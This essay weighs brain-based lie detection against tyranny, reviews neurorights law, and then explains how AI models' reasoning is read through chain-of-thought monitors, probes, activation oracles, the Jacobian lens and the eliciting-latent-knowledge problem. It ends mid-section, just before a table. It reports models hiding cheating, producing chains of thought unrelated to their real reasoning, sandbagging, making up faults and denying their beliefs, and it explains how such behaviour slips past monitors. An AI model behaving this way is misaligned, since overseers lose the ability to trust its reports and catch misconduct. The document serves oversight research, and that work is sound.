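Reliable lie detection could arrive before accurate mind reading. An essay published by Edge predicts that it will be much easier to achieve. A lie detector also requires an examiner to ask a question, so no one can use it to search through a person's thoughts for something to hold against them. A law could limit the questions to, say, the results of a model's safety tests, and a judge could check that the examiner had kept to that limit.

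But a lie detector would be enough for the ruler in Decker's argument, who has only one question for each officer. Another commenter compared asking how much alcohol somebody has drunk with asking whether she is loyal to the "Glorious Leader". A breathalyser can be used only for the first question, but a lie detector could be used for either, and only the rules people made for it would restrict it to harmless questions. The fewer questions a device can be used for, the less its safety depends on such rules. A machine that could detect only whether someone recognised a particular document would be more useful to an inspector of AI laboratories than to a tyrant, though a tyrant could still use it to find out who had read a banned pamphlet.

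### Privacy regardless of who is reading

Keller's argument is about consequences, so it would be much weaker if only good governments had the technology. One commenter suggested a stronger objection, that invading the privacy of a person's mind is wrong even if the people doing it are benign.

Wolpe (2011) writes in *My Take* that throughout human history, nobody could know what you were thinking unless you chose to reveal it. Mind reading would change that, and Wolpe, an ethicist at Emory University, wants to keep governments out of it. According to *Who Owns Your Brain Data?* (Bailey, 2023), Farahany defends a right to "cognitive liberty", which includes mental privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. This right would let people monitor and alter their own brains but not trespass on anyone else's.

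One reason for such a right is that people don't choose all their thoughts. Decker fears that society would "tear itself apart over intrusive thoughts", such as a flash of sexual attraction to a relative. He says that police in Britain already arrest about 12,000 people a year over online messages that might annoy or upset others, and doubts that a democracy that could read minds would restrain itself. A person can delete a cruel message before sending it, but if others can read her mind, they see the cruel thought before she can reject it. She might then avoid certain subjects, and never find out whether her doubts about them were sound.

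Farahany's version of the right would allow the head of an AI laboratory to take an honesty test if she freely agreed to it. Free agreement is harder to define. If all her competitors had passed and her investors would leave if she refused, she might consent to something she thought was wrong. But people often accept unwelcome conditions in return for power, and the public has a strong interest in how she uses hers. A junior engineer who needs the salary has a stronger claim not to be tested.

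One commenter asked whether the principle would also apply to AI systems. If a system had moral standing, meaning its interests mattered for its own sake, "don't build mindreading" would sound a lot like "don't build interpretability". Few people see interpretability as a threat to AI welfare.

Whether mental privacy should extend to AI systems depends on why it matters. If every being with moral standing has a right to it, then inspecting an AI system with moral standing would need a justification. If it matters because people who are watched become afraid to think, or because governments punish them for their thoughts, then it would extend only to systems that could be harmed in similar ways. Even a right to privacy can give way to a serious danger, just as a judge may permit a search of someone's home. Inspection might also benefit the system, for instance by revealing that it was suffering.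 Research on reading AI systems may not stay separate from research on reading human brains. Another commenter thought there was a decent chance that methods developed for understanding AI models would work on human brains with moderate changes.

### What the law protects

Chile was the first country to give such rights legal force. In 2017 the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste brought nearly 30 experts together at Columbia University, and they described the issue as one of human rights. Yuste later listed five "neurorights": mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental enhancement, and protection from biased algorithms. He then advised Guido Girardi, a Chilean senator, on an amendment to protect mental privacy. Chile's congress passed it unanimously in 2021.

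The amendment has had some effect. Girardi sued Emotiv, which makes an EEG headset, and *Scientific American* reports that Chile's Supreme Court ruled that the company had violated the new protection. Such rules are needed. When Yuste's foundation examined the user agreements of 30 neurotechnology companies, all of them claimed to own their users' brain data and most claimed the right to sell it.

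Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024. These laws restrict what companies do with the data and were not designed to stop a government from testing its own officials. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, but it is not binding.

Yuste wants a treaty and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors would have a difficult job, because the same headset could help a paralysed person write a letter and help a government question an officer. Only the software and the questions would differ. Jared Genser, a human rights lawyer who works with Yuste, prefers to extend the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. More than 170 countries would then have to protect mental privacy in their own laws. China has signed the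 covenant but never ratified it, and many countries that did ratify it still imprison people for what they say.

A law can restrain a government only if someone independent can enforce it. Chile's court could rule against a headset company, but a dictator who appoints the judges has little to fear from them. Rafferty points out that democracies have also withdrawn political protections when a crisis made them inconvenient, and expects the same to happen with brain data. Governments also often demand information from technology companies. Bailey (2017) argues that Fourth Amendment protections need strengthening once people's thoughts are stored outside their heads.

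The most durable rule may therefore be one that limits what companies keep. Tang warns that a brain scan may reveal much more in a year than it does today, because decoding methods keep improving. A hostile government could read the recordings of someone who wore a headset ten years earlier under a tolerant one. If the company has already deleted them, no later change in the law can bring them back. But this rule would be awkward for Conduit, whose method depends on a large collection of recordings.

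### Weighing safety against lasting tyranny

The worst outcome would be a tyranny that nobody could ever end. In Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also warned that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could make such a regime more likely.

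Rafferty argues that tyranny could become permanent without a world government. Today free countries sometimes become dictatorships, and dictatorships sometimes become free. If brain-computer interfaces protected dictators from their own people, and nuclear weapons protected them from invasion, countries could move in only one direction. Let a be the chance that a free country becomes a dictatorship in a given generation, and b the chance that a dictatorship becomes free. In the long run, the share of countries that are free settles at

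b ÷ (a + b)

If a is 10% and b is 20%, two-thirds of countries are free. If mind reading reduced b to 2%, the share would fall to one-sixth. If it reduced b to zero, every country would eventually be a dictatorship.

Much of Rafferty's case for zero rests on devices that write to the brain. A state that could punish a rebellious thought as it formed, or prevent people from feeling anger at the government, would have very little to fear. A headband that only reads could help a ruler find his opponents, but they would still exist, and he could still die, go bankrupt or lose a war. The example in which b falls to 2% is therefore a better guide to the danger from reading alone, though even that example is worrying.

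An earlier draft of the argument put numbers on the danger over the next hundred years. Its cautious estimate multiplied five guesses.

| Step | Guess |
|---|---|
| Companies develop sufficiently advanced interfaces and many people use them | 70% |
| Some governments use them to control their populations | 30% |
| Totalitarian rule spreads worldwide | 5% |
| It reaches everyone | 90% |
| It lasts indefinitely | 90% |

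The product is about 0.85%. A less cautious set of guesses gave 5.4%. The draft compared these figures with Caplan's, which comes to about 0.5% a century if the risk is spread evenly. But Caplan had already named brain scanning as something that could help dictators, so his figure and the new ones partly cover the same danger. The new figures also depend heavily on the guess about worldwide spread, for which there is almost no evidence.

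Even rough figures help to show what the safety benefit would have to be. Let t be the amount by which mind reading raises the chance of lasting tyranny, r the amount by which it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, and k how bad the tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. Leaving aside ordinary benefits and harms, developing the technology is worthwhile only if

r > k × t

Suppose the two outcomes are equally bad (k = 1) and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. Mind reading would then have to prevent about one in twelve of those catastrophes on the cautious estimate of t, and more than half on the higher estimate. A somewhat faster interface is unlikely to do that. A test that made an agreement between rival states possible might, but only if distrust was what had prevented one.

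A single company's decision has a smaller effect on both the benefits and the harms, because somebody else may build the technology later. Keller replies that the technology has no fixed arrival date, and that delaying a harmful technology is worth more when the world is changing fast. During a delay, governments could pass rules on stored recordings and researchers could look for defences. But if the safety benefits are real, people need them before or while AI becomes superhuman, so a five-year delay might lose most of them. Rulers may also need human loyalty less by then, if AI systems can do the work of soldiers and police.

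Keller has a further reason for delay, which is that dictators can use less accurate decoders than inspectors can. A dictator can benefit from a test that is right 90% of the time, because he doesn't mind ruining the careers of innocent people. Inspectors looking for a secret training run at a laboratory would need a test that almost never accused an honest employee. If decoders improve gradually, dictators will probably be able to use them to screen officers well before they are good enough for inspectors.

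## How the thoughts of AI models are read

The head of the AI laboratory could have her engineers read her model instead of sitting for a scan herself. Keller's objection would then be much weaker, since a tool that works only on AI models can't identify disloyal generals. Reading a model is also easier in some ways, because engineers have far better access to it than any scientist has to a brain.

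### Full access, no labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, that every layer reads and adds to. Before the first layer, the vector represents little more than which token it is. After the last layer, the model turns it into a score for every token that might come next. An engineer can record the vector at every layer without measurement noise. She can also replay an input from exactly the same state, whereas a human volunteer who hears a sentence twice may remember it the second time.

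The greatest advantage of a researcher who studies an AI model is that she can change an activation and see what happens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8. Its middle layers represented "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this representation with the one for "ant", the model answered 6, so it must have been using the representation of "spider" to work out the number of legs. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call this kind of experiment "a dream for neuroscientists".

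Saved vectors are hard to read because their numbers have no labels marking one as "spider" and another as "danger", and a single number usually has no meaning of its own. Models represent more concepts than their vectors have numbers, so they store each concept as a direction, a pattern spread across many numbers. For example, a vector of two numbers could hold only two concepts if each number stood for one. It can hold many more if the concepts are directions on a flat page, although neighbouring directions are easy to confuse.

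### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought is the easiest thing to read because it is already in words. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and each token becomes part of the model's input. Developers can have a monitor, usually a second language model, read all this text and flag anything suspicious.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect useful information in a model's written reasoning. The first is that hard tasks force a model to write. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only upwards through the layers while the model produces a token, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can take in a row. To take more, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the bottom layer, much as a person doing long multiplication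 writes down the partial sums. The second reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This habit is a weaker safeguard because training can change it.

Chains of thought can also be revealing because of how these models are usually trained. Developers reward the final answer and mostly leave the reasoning alone, so training gives models little incentive to make their reasoning look good. For example, models that cheat on a task have written "Let's hack" in their chains of thought.

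A model's written reasoning can still omit much of what led to its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote "spider", because its layers could identify the animal and count its legs in a single pass. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on a hard task, the visible reasoning might be harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays in the activations.

A chain of thought can also misstate the reasons for an answer. Dehaene and colleagues mention earlier research by the same Anthropic group, which found that a model's account of how it added two numbers bore little relation to how it did so. People make similar mistakes about themselves. In experiments on "choice blindness", volunteers confidently explain choices they never made.

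Training can make both problems worse. If developers reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, the model may learn to leave out whatever would lower its reward. Rewarding only the answers is safer, but then the model has no incentive to keep its reasoning understandable to people, and over a long period of training the wording could drift away from ordinary English.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure how readable a chain of thought is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes asking a language model to grade the chain for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes all the steps needed to reach the answer). These grades are easy to collect, but a clear and complete argument for an answer may not be the reasoning that produced it.

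OpenAI tests more directly whether a monitor can learn the truth from the text. A model performs a task, and the monitor answers a question about what it did, such as whether a hint in the prompt affected its answer. OpenAI already knows the right answer from other evidence. It scores the monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of real cases that the monitor catches × share of other cases that it correctly clears

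A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

### Astra's shorter reasoning

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The scores mostly recovered when its reasoning was longer.

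They did not recover everywhere. In one set of health questions, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change. In coding tasks with impossible requirements, Astra tended to describe its cheating as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more often wrote that it was getting around a restriction. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, and it may not be, but the effect on a monitor is much the same either way.

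OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured how well the model could control the text of its chain of thought and how well it could solve problems without writing any reasoning. Either ability could make a chain of thought less trustworthy. They tested control by telling the model, for instance, to avoid certain words or write only in lower case while it reasoned.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
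|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its chain of thought (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens of reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its chain of thought (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on mathematics without a chain of thought (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

One of OpenAI's examples shows the danger of a model being able to control its chain of thought. The researchers asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra answered correctly, but its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, so a reader would have learned nothing from it about how the model found the answer.

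The time horizon matters more for the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. If Astra can do tasks in its activations that take a skilled person half an hour, it can do many more tasks without writing out a chain of thought. AISI cautions that the figure may be too high, since Astra may have seen similar problems in training. But the argument still seems to hold for harder work. OpenAI chose difficult mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to solve them secretly while it worked on software. A monitor that could see all of Astra's writing and actions noticed the mathematics every time.

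It is not clear why Astra differs from Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which send information through the same layers repeatedly. This lets the model take more steps before it has to write anything, which is close to what Korbak and colleagues had warned about a year earlier. The experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Both men helped write the 2025 paper.

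OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in design do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and reports that this control increased during training. The design could still have contributed to Astra's ability to work without a chain of thought, which OpenAI found to be correlated with the control. OpenAI released the model anyway because its tests suggested that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. OpenAI is now investigating other ways to monitor models, including reading their activations.

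### How a probe works

A probe is the simplest of these. It looks for one property in an activation vector h and calculates

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The constant b sets the dividing line, so a positive score means the property is present.

Suppose engineers want to know whether a model has recognised that a user is in danger. They collect prompts in which someone reports taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, and others in which the dose is safe. They run the model on each prompt and save an activation vector from the same layer. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but suppose these have two. The vectors average (5, 2) for the dangerous doses and (2, 3) for the safe ones.

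An easy way to find w is to subtract one average from the other:

w = (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1)

The point halfway between the averages is (3.5, 2.5). For the dividing line to pass through it, the score there must be zero, so

b = −(3 × 3.5 − 1 × 2.5) = −8

A new prompt with the activation (5, 4) then scores 3 × 5 − 4 − 8 = 3, and the probe reports danger. One with the activation (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 − 1 − 8 = −3, and the probe reports no danger.

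Engineers often use a slower method called logistic regression, which starts from arbitrary weights. It converts each score into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 3 becomes about 95%. It then compares the probability with the known answer and adjusts w and b slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, until the weights barely change.

A probe can learn the wrong thing, just as the brain-scan program in Lee and colleagues' study responded to selfishness as well as lies. If all the dangerous prompts mention large numbers, the probe may detect large numbers. To prevent this, researchers can vary everything except the property they want to detect. When Gurnee and colleagues built probes for ideas such as "China", they wrote prompts with different clues to the same country and different questions about it.

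Even a probe that detects the right idea may be picking up something the model does not use. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with 90 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step. They divided the direction w for each idea into two parts. The smaller part, with about 10–15% of the probe's variance, consisted of directions that push the model towards saying particular words. Replacing this part with the matching part for another idea, such as France for China, changed the answer to match 61% of the time. Replacing the rest did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the word directions in later layers.

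Most of what these probes detected therefore accompanied the model's reasoning but had little effect on it. This may not matter to an engineer who only wants a warning, since a signal can be a useful sign of something without causing it, but it does matter if she plans to change the model's behaviour by editing the direction that her probe found.

A probe also detects only what its builders thought to look for. The laboratory head's engineers could build probes for a hundred kinds of misbehaviour and still miss a new kind that emerged in their model.

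### Putting activations into words

Another approach trains a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. It goes back to LatentQA, a collection of questions and answers about activations that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed the idea into a general tool, which works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers run the model they want to study on some text and save its activations.
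2. They feed these into a second language model, called an activation oracle, together with a question such as "What is the model trying to do?"
3. During training they use cases in which they know the right answer, and adjust the oracle until its answers match.
4. They then give it activations whose meaning they don't know and ask whatever they like.

An oracle is attractive because engineers can ask it an open question without building a new probe. Karvonen and colleagues found that training on a diverse mix of tasks produced oracles that could handle situations unlike those in their training. In auditing tests, where an investigator tries to uncover something hidden in a model, these oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods.

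It is hard to tell how much of an oracle's answer comes from reading the model's state. Activations carry traces of the text the model has just processed, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct this text and answer from that alone. If a user has asked for help with a tax return, an oracle that recovers the request can report that the model is "thinking about taxes", which anyone could infer from the conversation. Brain decoders have much the same problem when their language models predict the sentence from context. A fair test would be to give another language model the text without the activations and see whether it did as well.

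The same paper also finds faults in LatentQA as training material and proposes better conversations, activations from several layers and tokens at once, and training on text that the studied model wrote itself. It predicts that the largest improvements will come from a better training task, which nobody has found yet. Like any language model, an oracle will produce a fluent answer whether or not the activations support it.

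Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by calculating the words instead of training a model to supply them. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the question of how a small change in an activation would alter what the model says, now or later in the text. A table of numbers called a Jacobian gives the answer for one prompt. The researchers average these tables over a thousand prompts to get J, which describes what an activation generally disposes the model to say, whatever the particular context. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary are

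scores = W J h

where W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into words. An engineer reads the few words with the highest scores. Each word's score is again a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so the lens amounts to a ready-made probe for every word the model knows, and it needs no labelled examples.

When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively higher layers, although the model wrote only the answer. They also repeated the spider experiment on 50 similar questions, choosing the replacements at random. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

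In a safety test, an auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded one of its research teams. The model ignored them in its reply. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, so the model had apparently recognised a trick and not mentioned it.

A list of words still needs interpreting, because the same word can appear for different reasons. "Fake" accompanied a correct suspicion, but it also appeared when Opus 4.6 failed to find a fault in some software and decided to make one up, and when Sonnet 4.5 recognised that a scenario was a test. Only the surrounding text distinguishes these cases. The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and gives little but noise in the first third of the layers.

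More importantly, much of a model's work doesn't involve these words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the words to an image that pops into a person's head, rather than to the brain activity that controls breathing. The word directions never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations, it named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. The lens might also fail to show a bad habit that training had made automatic.

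Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, but others have begun to check it. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

The lens may be most useful when a model writes out little of its chain of thought. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest word directions in Sonnet 4.5 and gave it school mathematics problems. Its performance suffered much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it could write down the intermediate results. If later models write less and keep more of their reasoning in their activations, as Astra seems to do, the lens might recover some of the reasoning missing from the text. Nobody has yet published such a test on Astra.

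### Following work that is too long to check

These methods could also help people keep pace with a model, since they address reading and judging, which a thought-reading headband leaves almost untouched. If a supervisor spends 90% of her time on these and a good summary lets her do them ten times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/10) = 5.3

Summaries could save even more time on long tasks. At 238 words a minute, a chain of thought of 60,000 words takes more than four hours to read, while a 600-word summary takes two and a half minutes. Activations are impractical to read without some kind of summary. If the lens gives ten words at each of 25 layers for every token, 10,000 tokens of text produce 2.5 million words, which would take about 175 hours to read.

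All this depends on the summary being faithful, and errors can enter in both the chain of thought and the summary. If the chain of thought includes 80% of the decisions that mattered, and the summary keeps 90% of those, the supervisor learns of 72%. The missing decisions may well include the ones she most needed to see, because a model is more likely to leave out a step that it takes automatically or has learned not to mention.

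She can check the summary against the full text by sampling. If the summary misrepresents 5% of the passages, comparing 60 random passages gives her about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Checking the chain of thought against the computation is harder. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering the text partway through and seeing whether the answer changes. If the engineers delete a step that supposedly determined the answer and the model still reaches the same conclusion, the step may not have contributed to it, though the model may also have redone the step without writing it down.

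People outside OpenAI can read only the parts of a model's reasoning that the company chooses to provide, though an engineer inside can read all of it. OpenAI reports that when AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks through the ordinary user interface, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had access to Astra's chain of thought for two of its three days of testing. It had never had access to Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

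### From models to brains

A commenter on Keller's essay warned that interpretability methods would work on human brains with moderate changes. If that is right, research on reading AI models would also help the rulers Keller fears. The evidence that these methods would work on brains is thin so far, and it differs from method to method.

Probing does not need to be transferred from AI models to brains, because many brain decoders already learn from labelled examples in much the same way. Some of these decoders can match brain signals to a language model's word vectors. This suggests that brains and models share some structure, though perhaps only that both represent which words have similar meanings.

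An activation oracle would be much harder to build for a brain. Researchers can produce as many labelled activations as they like by giving a model new text, but they can't collect a person's private thoughts paired with their true wording. A Jacobian lens would be harder still, because it requires knowing how a small change in each number in an activation would affect everything the model might go on to say. Engineers can calculate this because they have the model's complete program, whereas a neuroscientist would have to disturb a person's neurons a few at a time and listen to what the person said next.

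Ideas may transfer between research on brains and research on models more easily than tools do, and so far most have come from research on brains. Gurnee and colleagues took their main hypothesis from global workspace theory, which holds that a thought becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Dehaene and colleagues, who helped develop the theory, asked whether the model showed "ignition", the sudden commitment to one interpretation that they observe in people. Gurnee and colleagues then blended the vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the model's early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, they settled sharply on one country or the other.

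Dehaene and colleagues also see important differences. The brain sustains a thought by passing signals back and forth between regions, which a transformer doesn't do within a single pass, and they think the brain probably has specialised cells for broadcasting. They propose looking in the prefrontal cortex for the kind of overlapping code that language models use, and cite tentative evidence of one from recent recordings. If neuroscientists found it, they would have a better idea of what to look for in a brain, but they would still need to record from large numbers of individual neurons, which no headband can do.

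## Can reading a model verify that it is honest?

A summary of a model's reasoning can save a supervisor a lot of time even if it is sometimes wrong. Verifying that the model is honest is harder, because people would rely on the result instead of checking the model's work.

Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* explains the appeal of mind-reading with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to help her and others want to rob her, but she struggles to tell them apart because the dishonest ones can say whatever she wants to hear. If she could read their minds, she could learn their intentions without understanding the business.

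People who supervise a superhuman model may be unable to check its work. Proponents of reading the model argue that it has beliefs, that engineers can find them in its activations, and that comparing them with its statements will expose its lies. If the comparison exposes none, they argue, people can trust the model's answers, even the ones they can't check.

### What it means for a model to believe something

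Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. If a dog wants food and believes there is some on the table, it will probably go to the table. Anyone who knows two of the three (what the dog wants, believes and does) can make a reasonable guess at the third.

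This is harder with a language model. Biologists can usually guess what an animal wants, but researchers are often unsure what a model wants or believes. A chatbot also does little except talk, so researchers have few other actions to compare with its words.

Experiments can partly make up for this. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to assume that the user was a woman, or that the user was a man, and to deny making that assumption. When a user asked one of them to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. When asked whether it believed the user was male or female, it answered that it had no information. The translation is good evidence of a belief because the task was not about gender. On questions unlike those in their training, the better pair of models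 acted on the hidden gender 78% of the time. Even a model that firmly held the belief would not do so every time, since most of the questions could be answered without it.

A model might behave as if it had a belief even if no readable part of the network contains that belief. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector*, by Smith and colleagues, raises this possibility and suggests that beliefs and intentions may belong to the model as a whole. It draws an analogy with a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, although the program may contain nothing that represents them. It may just search through possible moves and keep finding that discovered attacks work.

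Some of a model's thoughts can be found, as the experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant" showed. Deception also leaves traces. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions of these trained to reason. But the researchers found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that encoded the difference. Some may duplicate the same information, but others may correspond to different kinds of deception, in which case a probe that tracked one kind could miss the rest.

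### The diamond in the vault

Even if a model's beliefs are readable, engineers still have to make sure that they are reading what the model believes, and not something that happened to match its beliefs in every case they examined. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), whose title refers to what a model knows but does not report, explains this difficulty using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond.

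The system can operate many devices in the vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then chooses the plan whose predicted video people would like best. Many plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge only the video. A plan that puts a fake diamond on the pedestal, or tampers with the camera, would also produce a reassuring video.

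The predictor must have accounted for the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. The engineers therefore add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple plans that people can follow, including clumsy attempts at tampering that anyone would notice.

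This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator reports where the predictor's calculations place the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person who saw the plan and the video would believe.

Suppose the engineers train the reporter on 10,000 cases, all of which people have labeled correctly. In each case, what a person would believe matches what the predictor's calculations show, so both reporters answer every case correctly. Training adjusts a reporter only to reduce its errors, and neither makes any, so the engineers can't use the scores to choose between them.

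Now a stronger AI system produces 1,000 new plans, and 40 of them steal the diamond in ways that fool everyone who watches the video.

| Cases | Correct answers from the direct translator | Correct answers from the human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 training cases | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 960 new cases that people judge correctly | 960 | 960 |
| 40 new cases that fool people | 40 | 0 |

The human simulator is right in 96% of the new cases, but its 40 errors are exactly the thefts that people needed it to catch. Testing it against people's answers would not reveal these errors, because people would get the same 40 cases wrong. They would score the human simulator at 1,000 out of 1,000 and the direct translator at 960.

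Mistakes in the training labels have a similar effect. If people had mislabelled 20 of the 10,000 cases, the human simulator would have matched all the labels and the direct translator only 9,980 of them, so training would have favoured the human simulator.

All of this can happen even if the AI system is not trying to deceive anyone. An honesty probe could fail in the same way if engineers trained it on safety assessments that people had labelled as true or false, because it might learn to detect what people find convincing instead of what the model knows.

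It is hard to predict whether training would produce the direct translator or the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that it would produce the direct translator, because the predictor already contains the necessary understanding and the reporter only has to put it into words. That is easy when the predictor represents the world in terms similar to a person's. If it tracks what is at every point in space, for instance, the reporter can search those points for the diamond. But a superhuman model may use concepts that people lack, and translating these could be much harder than imitating a person. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, warns that simply searching for a way to map the model's picture of the world onto a person's may produce the human simulator.

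### Proposed answers

Christiano and colleagues tested their ideas in a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a situation where it might fail. The breaker needs only one possible situation, even an unlikely one.

One idea was to collect harder and more varied training cases. But if better instruments let people label harder cases correctly, a reporter could learn to simulate people with those instruments, and it would still fail on cases that fooled even them. Another idea was to add a training penalty that would favour the direct translator even when both reporters gave the same answers. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the versions they considered were not enough.

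Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another strategy, suggested by entrants in the contest, that compares two worlds with identical videos. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the engineers could rule out a pure human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could also earn the reward by letting its answers depend on something else the camera can't see, such as the temperature inside a wall.

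A later approach, in Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, tries to separate cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay. It does this by looking for familiar predictions that the model has reached in an unfamiliar way. Engineers might then catch tampering without translating any of the model's concepts, but they would also have to investigate every harmless plan that was unusual. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) moves from thought experiments to real language models, using probes to look for patterns in activations that indicate the truth even when the model's answer is false.

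Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues still listed eliciting a model's beliefs among the main gaps in any argument about what a model believes. The breaker's cases are deliberately extreme. Training may well produce direct translators in practice, but people will find that hard to confirm if they can't label the hardest cases.

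### Lie detectors for models

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using simple facts paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they then tested the probes on quite different behaviour, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging).

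They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the method required the average score of each answer. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers. That would still be useful, but if lies are rare, a 1% false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than detections, as with tests on people.

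Other tests in 2025 were discouraging. Cooney and colleagues report that the main types of detector often performed close to chance on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models told on instruction or after training. Researchers at Anthropic found that probes like Apollo's also did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In a later, larger comparison, Cooney and colleagues instructed 31 open models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that the models could answer correctly. All four detectors they tried tended to do better on more capable models, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to read a superhuman one. They also tested the detectors on 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a habit of inventing academic citations.

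The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three of the detectors. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5.

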